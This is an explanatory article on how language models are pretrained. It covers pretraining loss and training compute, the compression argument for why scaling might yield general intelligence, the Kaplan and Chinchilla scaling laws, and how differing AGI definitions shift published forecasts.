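# Compute scaling, unsupervised learning and forecasts of artificial general intelligence

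## What is being forecast, and what do the terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at almost all cognitive work, unlike AI that does one thing well, such as playing chess. Researchers, companies and forecasting groups have published many estimates of when it will exist. Much of this forecasting starts from the observation that AI models have become better at a wide range of tasks as developers have trained them with more computation on more text. The argument is that if this trend continues, it will eventually lead to AGI.

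The models in question are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The argument is easier to judge if you know roughly how developers build them and what they measure in the process.

### How developers build a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often whole words if the words are common or fragments if they are rare. The model is a very large mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens and gives, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Adjustable numbers called parameters determine how the function calculates these probabilities, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Before training, the parameters are random, so the predictions are useless.

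Unsupervised pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The developer runs an enormous body of web pages, books and computer code through the model. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the token that is really there. It then shifts every parameter slightly in whichever direction would have made the real token more probable. This happens over trillions of tokens. The stage is "unsupervised" because nobody has to label the data: the text supplies its own answers. (Some researchers prefer the term "self-supervised", for the same reason.)

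The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text and not much else. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, since lists of questions also occur on the web.

All training after this point is post-training. Part of it is showing the model examples of good answers. Another part, which has grown a great deal since 2024, is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. Mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass a test suit this method because software can check the results. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the "harness" lets it apply the knowledge. The harness is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code.

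### Pretraining loss

The main number developers watch during pretraining is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. It is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss would be zero if the model gave probability 1 to every actual token, and giving an actual token a tiny probability raises it sharply.

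Suppose a passage continues with three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The loss is the average of their negative logarithms, 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, which is 1.386. It is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is its exponential. Here the perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. If more training raised the last probability from 0.125 to 0.25, the loss would fall to 1.155 and the perplexity to about 3.2.

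No model can bring the loss on ordinary text down to zero. Different people finish the sentence "my favourite food is" differently, and training cannot reveal which of them wrote a given page. Researchers therefore distinguish the reducible loss, which more parameters and data can remove, from the loss that remains because text is unpredictable. Losses can be compared only on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Code has a rigid grammar and usually gives a lower loss than prose, so losses on code and on novels should not be plotted on the same chart.

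### Training compute

Most of the cost of pretraining is the cost of arithmetic. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The training compute of a model is the total number of such operations that went into training it. (Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, often written FLOPS, which is easily confused with the total.) For pretraining there is a simple approximation:

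training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training uses per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more.

Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 190 years. Ten thousand such chips would need a week, and in practice rather longer, because chips are idle part of the time while data is transferred. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens would quadruple the compute required. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters usually count in orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten.

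The rule is rough. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only that fraction. The rule also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model must generate many attempts at a task before any can be rewarded. The operations used to generate those attempts must be added to the total.

As training compute grows, researchers also keep finding methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations, which is called improving algorithmic efficiency. To combine the two, forecasters multiply training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date and call the product effective compute. If methods have become three times as efficient since that date, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

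### What counts as AGI

Forecasters define AGI in widely different ways. Some definitions cover all work, while others cover only work that doesn't require a body. Some compare AI with a typical worker, and others with the best expert in the field. Some also set a maximum price for the AI's work.

In one of the more exact definitions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel whether, before 2100, most panel members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert put the probability at 80%. If it does happen,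 the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates assume that it happens this century, the overall probability reaches 50% somewhat after 2050.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses a definition of AGI that is at least as demanding: a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also forecasts an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. These dates are about two decades earlier than the panel's 2050, at least partly because automating software engineering is a much narrower achievement than outperforming professionals in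 every desk job. The AI Futures Project has since clarified that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down.

The definition of general AI can change a forecast by years, even when the forecasters are roughly the same. In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Barnett (2020) put that question to users of Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from large numbers of people. Around October 2025, their estimate was October 2033. The estimate for a "weakly general" system, from a separate question on the same site, was August 2027, about six years earlier.

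The biggest survey of AI researchers shows a much larger gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. This gap is also harder to explain, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two events ought to fall close together.

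Grace and colleagues could not say what produced the 69-year gap. The second group had first estimated when four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and thinking through concrete cases may have made them more cautious. Only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers will actually replace workers, although they were told to consider only feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review, makes the same mistake when it describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

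The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents asked for the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence reaches 50% gave a date 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities in fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away. The 2047 figure combines both sets of answers, and it probably deserves less weight as the field's considered judgement than it usually gets.

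Forecasts also use the same name for different things. Sarma and colleagues record that an earlier survey used "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for systems that do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a far lower bar than doing every task. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project, uses HLMI for "human-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which excludes manual work. The median forecast among its participants was 2030, 17 years earlier than the surveyed researchers' 2047. The two groups were made up of different people and answered two years apart, so the definition can explain only part of that gap.

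Some people think AGI has already arrived. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that OpenAI suggested AGI may have arrived, or be about to, with its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thinks "we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia agreed. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI earlier, arguing in Musser's article that the first large language models were already general, if not very good. On this view generality is separate from level of skill, so a clumsy early chatbot can count as general while a pocket calculator with superhuman arithmetic does not. The view is coherent, but it puts AGI in the past, so forecasters who want a future date have to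 build a level of skill into the definition.

Forecast dates can also refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, perhaps inside one company, from when it is used in ordinary products and when it measurably affects the economy. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. AI may well spread faster, since a company can release software worldwide in a day. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

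### From compute to AGI

The argument behind compute-based forecasts is that compute and data grow, which lowers the loss. As the loss falls, ability rises, and at some point it reaches the threshold the forecaster has chosen for AGI.

The first link depends on money, chips, electricity and the supply of text. Researchers describe the second with scaling laws. Wolfe's *Scaling Laws for LLMs* defines a scaling law as an equation for how a model's loss falls as some quantity, such as training compute, increases. Developers fit the equation to small training runs and use it to predict the loss of large ones.

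The third link connects loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, to what the model can do for its users. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks the performance people perceive in practice. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* is more guarded, saying that even when researchers extrapolate a trend correctly, it remains unclear how the result will show up in what a model does.

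Ability therefore has to be measured separately, and two measures are in common use. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for general ability, which the research group Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. (Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI.) Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of about 154, give or take a few points. The speed-up it reports roughly coincided with the shift to reinforcement learning, which is a reason to doubt that pretraining loss alone determines ability.

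The other measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute cites a May 2026 result from the evaluation group METR, which put the horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes for 80% reliability on software tasks. A model's horizon is longer at 50% reliability than at 80%.

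At the fourth link, the definition of AGI sets the level of capability a system must reach. In its mid-2026 model, the AI Futures Project put the leading systems at 161 on the ECI, gaining 15 points a year. If that pace held, a forecaster who required a score 30 points higher would predict AGI two years later without changing any belief about the technology. The group does not assume a constant pace, and it describes the idea that training compute is one number that determines capability as "increasingly fraught".

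The four links depend on one another, so forecasters cannot estimate each one separately and then combine the results. If ability stopped rising, for example, investors would have less reason to pay for the next increase in compute. There is also a feedback loop, because AI systems that speed up AI research bring better methods sooner, and better methods raise effective compute.

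## Why expect compute and unsupervised learning together to produce general intelligence?

In 2018 researchers at OpenAI began to argue that growing compute and unsupervised learning each remove the other's limit. Compute alone gives little reason to expect AGI, because a developer with thousands of chips and a small set of labelled examples soon runs out of training material. Unsupervised learning removes that limit by letting the developer train on raw text. But it also gives little reason by itself, because a model small enough to train on a single chip learns little more than spelling and common phrases, even with the whole web to learn from. With more chips, the developer can train a larger model that learns more than the text's surface patterns.

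Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers will go on multiplying the compute they use to train a single model.
2. Extra compute helps only if there is enough to learn from, and people cannot label examples fast enough to supply it.
3. Raw text needs no labels, so a model that learns by predicting text can make use of far more compute.
4. Predicting varied text very well takes knowledge of, and reasoning about, the things the text describes.
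5. Neural networks will become that good at prediction with an amount of compute and text that developers can obtain.

Therefore, scaling up this kind of training will probably produce general intelligence.

The claim about labels has an exception, because a program that plays a game against itself makes its own training data. Compute can therefore replace labelled examples wherever software can simulate a task and keep score. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat in June 2018 that the company's program for the video game Dota 2 played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. Nobody could simulate a conversation or a court case like that, so developers needed another source of data for most of what people do with language.

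### How the argument took shape

The evidence on compute came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At the start of that period, AlexNet learned to classify images from 1.2 million labelled examples, using about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At the end, AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, using about 300,000 times as much. Moore's law, the long-standing trend for computer chips, has a doubling time of about two years and would have given a sevenfold rise over the same period.

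OpenAI's researchers counted the operations in each model where they could. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips did useful work a third of the time. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and an error of that size hardly matters when the total rise is 300,000-fold. Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

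OpenAI supplied the other half of the argument in 2018, when it announced GPT-1, the first of the models that led to ChatGPT. The company joined the two halves by writing that unsupervised learning removes the need for human labelling and so "also scales well with current trends of increasing compute".

In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a model to predict the text of more than 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it further on labelled examples of particular tasks. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. To measure how much the books had helped, they trained the same network on the labelled examples alone, and its average score on eight tests fell from 74.7 to 59.9.

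The model could also perform some tasks before it had seen any labelled examples, and this result matters more for the scaling argument. The researchers gave it a film review, added the word "very", and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. This method classified about 80% of reviews correctly. The researchers tried similar methods on other tasks, and performance rose steadily as pretraining went on.

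GPT-1 took a month to train on eight graphics chips, using about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero had used nearly 2,000 times as much. Developers could therefore increase the compute used to train language models more than a thousandfold without exceeding what AlphaGo Zero had used.

In talks that year Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, called near-term AGI a serious possibility. This is a much weaker claim than a forecast, because to defend it they only had to show that nobody knew any of the premises to be false, whereas someone who says AGI is likely by a given date has to show that all of them are probably true. In a September keynote, *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI* (2018), Brockman credited the company's recent results to simple ideas combined with large amounts of computation. He told VentureBeat, "We're in a bit of a fog," and said nobody knew whether the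 same simple ideas would go further.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that for 70 years researchers had tried to build human knowledge into their programs and had kept losing to general methods that could use more computation. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, and the same thing happened in Go 20 years later. Statistical methods also outperformed methods built on human knowledge in speech recognition and computer vision.

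The essay supports only part of the case for scaling language models, though people often cite it for that purpose. Sutton names search and learning as the methods that scale, and does not discuss unsupervised learning. He also expects more computation because it keeps getting cheaper, but falling prices accounted for only a small part of the growth in compute that OpenAI measured between 2012 and 2018.

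GPT-2 provided evidence that language models in particular improve with size. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained the model on millions of web pages. On a test of answering questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the test's 127,000 training examples. Across tasks, multiplying the number of parameters by a given factor raised scores by a roughly constant amount.

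GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) turned this result into a general theory. Under the strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Under the weak version, which Branwen attributed to Google DeepMind, AGI will need very large models, but researchers must also invent its parts one by one.

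Branwen had expected the gains from scale to be tailing off by about 100 billion parameters, but they weren't. However, the essay overstates GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2. It reports that the loss roughly halved, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was closer to a quarter, and even that compares losses measured on different text. If anything, the correction helps the hypothesis, because a smaller improvement in prediction brought the new abilities. Still, Branwen knew of nobody who had made a quantitative prediction of when those abilities would appear.

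### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Supporters usually argue from compression that good prediction requires understanding. Mathematicians have proved that a good predictor is a good compressor. Experiments show that larger language models compress better and compress more kinds of data. Supporters hope, but have not shown, that good enough compression amounts to general intelligence and that developers can reach that level.

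The proof starts from the fact that a compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely things and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal code for something with probability p is −log₂ p bits long, or 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and 3 bits for 1/8. The three tokens in the earlier example of pretraining loss had these probabilities, so the ideal code for that passage takes 6 bits, or 2 bits per token. The loss of 1.386 is the same quantity in different units (2 × 0.693, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2).

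Arithmetic coding gets very close to this ideal. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the actual token's share, divides that among the possible second tokens in the same way, and repeats the process for the rest of the passage. In the example, the interval shrinks to a width of 1/2, then 1/8, then 1/64. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole passage, and writing one down takes about 6 bits. Anyone with the same model can reproduce the divisions and recover the text exactly.

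Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, show that the code for a whole text is at most 2 bits longer than the ideal, which is negligible for a book. So when developers train a model to lower its loss, they are also training it to compress text.

Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder than the reverse. Sutskever said in his 2023 talk *An Observation on Generalization* that compressors and predictors correspond one to one. Mazor and colleagues prove that this is too strong if computing time is limited. The correspondence then holds for compressors that preserve alphabetical order, so that texts earlier in the alphabet get earlier codes. It fails for other compressors if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

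A good compressor can't always be turned into a good predictor. Suppose each file contains a long string of random-looking digits followed by the short key from which a program generated them. A compressor can look at the whole file and store only the key, but a model reading from left to right can't predict the digits because it hasn't reached the key yet. The argument about AGI relies only on the opposite direction, from predictor to compressor, which always holds.

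Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained mainly on text. They used it with arithmetic coding to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, image fragments and recorded speech. The table gives each compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
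|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 (used in 7-Zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| Small model trained only on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

(The paper's abstract gives somewhat better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech.)

The small model did well on Wikipedia but made images and speech more than twice as large. Chinchilla beat the standard compressors on both, although its developers had not deliberately trained it on either. It picked up the patterns from the data already in its context. This is good evidence that a large model trained on varied text learns something more general than the statistics of English, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the model's size from the effect of the data's variety.

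These percentages leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, so storing them with the compressed gigabyte would take about 140 times as much space as the original data. Delétang and colleagues conclude that a model of this kind saves space overall only on terabytes of data or more. Any fixed amount of data has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters take up more space than they save. Compression is therefore an argument for scaling models and data together.

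### From compression to understanding

In an interview quoted in *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), Sutskever says that "predicting the next token well means you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, a prevailing view is now that effective compression can give rise to intelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, restated the argument in 2026.

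Branwen gives the most concrete version of the argument, tracing how a model's loss, measured in bits per character, falls during training. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits. Once it has learned how common each letter is, it needs about 5, and learning words and punctuation brings that down to 3 or 4. Learning which words often occur together brings it below 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense, and between 1 and 2 it can write a few sentences that sound human.

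The remaining errors are ones that a person would avoid by understanding the text. A model might write that Janelle ate ice cream because "he" likes sweet things, or describe someone as alive and, ten sentences later, as dead. To predict such passages correctly, the model has to keep track of who Janelle is and who has died.

Branwen argues that a model will memorise examples at first but later learn a general rule. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a method of addition, so it starts by memorising them. The web contains far more sums than the network can store, and eventually the method takes less space and predicts better. This is plausible, but it depends on the training data including enough varied examples, and on training finding the method.

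These numbers are also a reason for doubt. Branwen estimates that guessing every "he" and "she" at random would raise a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, and that losing track of who is alive would raise it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Training therefore provides only a faint signal for learning consistency and reasoning, and a model might lower its loss just as much by memorising more names and dates. For reasons like this, Branwen once found the thesis "logically impeccable" but unconvincing, since learning to reason might have needed more text than exists, or impossibly large models. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind, so Branwen's current view rests on experimental results, which do not show how far the improvement will continue.

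Branwen also proposed a target. People predict English text at about 0.7 bits per character, and Branwen asks how anyone could deny that a model understood if it beat that figure and predicted every string as well as a person. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, or about 0.66 bits per 8-bit character. By this rough comparison, Chinchilla had already passed the target, yet it was far from AGI.

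The comparison is unfair in some ways, since the Wikipedia file contains a lot of repetitive formatting code and Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. The human figure is also uncertain. Claude Shannon's 1951 experiments, in which people guessed the next letter, gave estimates from 0.6 to 1.3 bits. Even without these problems, a human-level average loss would not be good evidence of human-level reasoning, because a model can make up for weak reasoning by remembering far more facts than any person. Predicting every string as well as a person is a much better test, but an average cannot show whether a model passes it.

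In a 2023 talk, Sutskever tried to give the idea a firmer basis. In supervised learning, theorems guarantee that a model with low error on enough labelled examples will also do well on new examples of the same kind. Unsupervised learning has no such guarantee, because the developer trains the model to predict text but wants it to do something else.

Sutskever asks the audience to imagine two datasets. X is a huge body of unlabelled text and Y is the task, say exam questions with their answers. A perfect compressor would store both together in no more space than it needs to store them separately:

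K(X, Y) ≤ K(X) + K(Y), give or take a small constant

Here K is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. If X and Y have something in common, such as the rules of arithmetic, a program that outputs both needs to include it only once, so the left side is smaller. The difference measures how much X can help with Y. No other compressor can beat K by more than the length of its own code, because the shortest program could include that compressor. Anyone who could calculate K could therefore get all the help with Y that X can provide.

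Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, is provably uncomputable. Sutskever connects it to real models by analogy, treating a neural network as a kind of small computer program and training as a search through such programs. He argues that larger networks come closer to the perfect compressor because they can represent more programs. No theorem says that training finds the shortest program or anything near it, and Sutskever admitted that "lots of waving of hands is needed". The forum post *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* describes another mismatch, raised by someone in the audience, which is that the order of the data affects how a neural network trains but makes no difference to Kolmogorov complexity.

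A more serious problem for forecasters is that even a perfect compressor, which would extract everything in X that helps with Y, might not find enough in X. Sutskever acknowledges that unlabelled data may turn out to be useless for the task. We can't determine from the theory of compression whether human writing contains enough to learn every kind of cognitive work, because that depends on the writing itself.

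In Sutskever's own test outside language, OpenAI trained a model like GPT-2 to predict the next pixel of an image. The better it predicted, the more useful its internal representations became for classifying images. After further training, it reached 99% accuracy on a standard set of small pictures. But OpenAI's *Image GPT* notes that the method needed significantly more compute than rival methods to produce competitive results. So the same principle can work in another domain and still require too much compute to be practical there.

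The evidence is better for text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) found that models' scores on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics rise almost linearly with how well they compress text. This correlation is among existing models, and the hope is that it will hold all the way to AGI.

### Why fast compute growth can count against near-term AGI

Many people took OpenAI's compute figures as a sign that AGI was closer than they had thought. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the figures could just as easily mean it was further away, because if compute had been growing faster than people realised, each increase had produced less progress than they thought.

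Training compute doubled about 18 times in the six years to 2018. Under Moore's law it would have grown sevenfold, or just under three doublings. Anyone who assumed that compute was following Moore's law would therefore have overestimated the progress from each doubling by a factor of more than six. If compute were the main cause of progress and its growth then fell back to Moore's law, progress would slow by the same factor.

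Garfinkel also argued that such rapid growth was less likely to last, citing *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), which forecast that it would run into physical and financial limits within the decade. In other fields, people usually treat this pattern as bad news. Drug companies have spent more and more on research without finding new drugs any faster, and people don't conclude from the spending that a breakthrough is near. Garfinkel thought AI researchers would need a good reason to see their own field differently.

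One possible reason is that AGI needs a threshold amount of compute, perhaps about as much as the human brain uses. Compute would then reach the threshold sooner if it grew faster, say in five years instead of ten. But anyone who argues this has to estimate the threshold, show that compute will reach it before growth slows, and show that reaching it is nearly enough. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could do all three convincingly. The growth figures only help to estimate when compute would reach a given threshold, not whether that threshold is right or whether passing it would be enough.

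Garfinkel is right about the compute trend alone, but his objection is weaker against the joint argument, because the return on compute depends on what developers use it for. AlphaGo Zero used its compute to learn one board game, and we can infer little from that about what the same amount would achieve in predicting text. By Branwen's figures, GPT-3 used almost 4,000 times as much compute as GPT-1 but only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Most of the increase from GPT-1 to GPT-3 came from applying an existing scale of compute to text, and hardly depended on the trend continuing. Developers could make that switch only once. Going beyond GPT-3 required larger training runs than anyone had paid for before, and the 3.4-month doubling did not last.

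## What do scaling laws say, and how far do they hold?

The case for scaling depends on how much a developer gains from each increase in compute, and scaling laws quantify this gain for pretraining loss. They are nearly always power laws, in which the loss is proportional to some quantity, such as compute, raised to a fixed negative exponent. If the exponent is −0.1, every tenfold increase in that quantity reduces the loss by about 21%, regardless of the starting point. A power law is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, so it is easy to extend to models that nobody has trained yet.

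Hestness and colleagues made the first measurements of how error scales across many applications in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). In translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition, error fell as a power law of the amount of training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues pointed out in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) that this gave no way to predict the error of a model of a particular size. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Caballero, Jaini and colleagues credit Rosenfeld's group with the first formula to combine model size and amount of data, with one term for each.

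At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then measured language models over a far wider range, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They found three power laws, each of which applies when only one thing limits the model:

- loss ∝ 1/N^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- loss ∝ 1/D^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens
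- loss ∝ 1/C^0.050, where C is training compute, divided in the best way between parameters and tokens

Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

These formulas can't hold forever, because the loss they predict approaches zero as scale increases, and the loss on real text doesn't. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off in their data, but wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually".

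### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later a group at DeepMind put the levelling off into the equation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
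- E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is unpredictable.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. The exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text, and β sets how quickly more text reduces it.
- A and B are constants that set how large the two terms are to begin with.

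The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The terms A/N^α and B/D^β together make up the reducible loss.

The formula implies that the large models of the time were trained on too little text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or about 1.99. Most of the reducible loss is the 0.25 that comes from limited text, and a larger model could have lowered the loss by at most 0.05. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%.

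### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most new compute on larger models. They estimated that, for compute C, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as only C^0.27, so a developer with 100 times the compute should train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated both exponents at about 0.5, which means training a model 10 times as large on 10 times the text. Until Chinchilla, developers mostly followed the earlier advice, training GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

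Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far training shifts the parameters at each step. Developers lower it gradually, and a model reaches its best loss only if the rate has come down by the time training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one fixed schedule for all their models, so the losses they measured partway through a run were higher than a shorter run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached. This made large models trained briefly look worse than they were at small compute budgets, and so exaggerated how fast the best model size grows with compute.

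In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) found that much of the disagreement came from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. A language model contains a large table, the embedding, that turns each token in its vocabulary into a list of numbers. Kaplan's team left the embedding out of the parameter count, N, because doing so gave "significantly cleaner scaling laws". This makes little difference in a large model, but in a tiny one the embedding holds most of the parameters.

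A table in Porian and colleagues' *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) illustrates the size of the effect. Kaplan's method counts 0.33 million parameters in a model that has 5.2 million, and 826 million in one that has 902 million. The larger model is 174 times the size of the smaller one, but about 2,500 times its size by Kaplan's count. A researcher using that count will conclude that the best model size rises much faster with compute than it does. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with Kaplan's count and Kaplan's small models, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

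Other researchers have mostly upheld the equal split. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that some of the model sizes listed in the Chinchilla paper are about 7% larger than the standard formula gives, but that the advice holds after they are corrected. Forecasters still have reason for caution, because Kaplan's lines were straight over many orders of magnitude, yet the advice drawn from them was wrong for models only about a hundred times larger.

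### What ten times the compute buys

The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for parameters and text, but a forecaster usually wants to know what happens to the loss as compute grows. Getting there takes a little calculus. Training compute is C = 6ND, so for a fixed budget the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), and the reducible loss depends only on N:

reducible loss = A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger model shrinks the first term and, by leaving less compute for text, raises the second. The best size is where the two effects balance, which is where the derivative is zero:

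αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, the two terms always stay in the same proportion to each other. Combining this with C = 6ND gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

and putting that N back into A/N^α gives

reducible loss ∝ 1/C^(αβ/(α+β))

The exponent on compute is smaller than α or β because the developer has to use extra compute for both more parameters and more text. If α and β are equal, the compute exponent is half their shared value.

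With Hoffmann's published constants, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30% (10^−0.154 ≈ 0.70), and halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154)).

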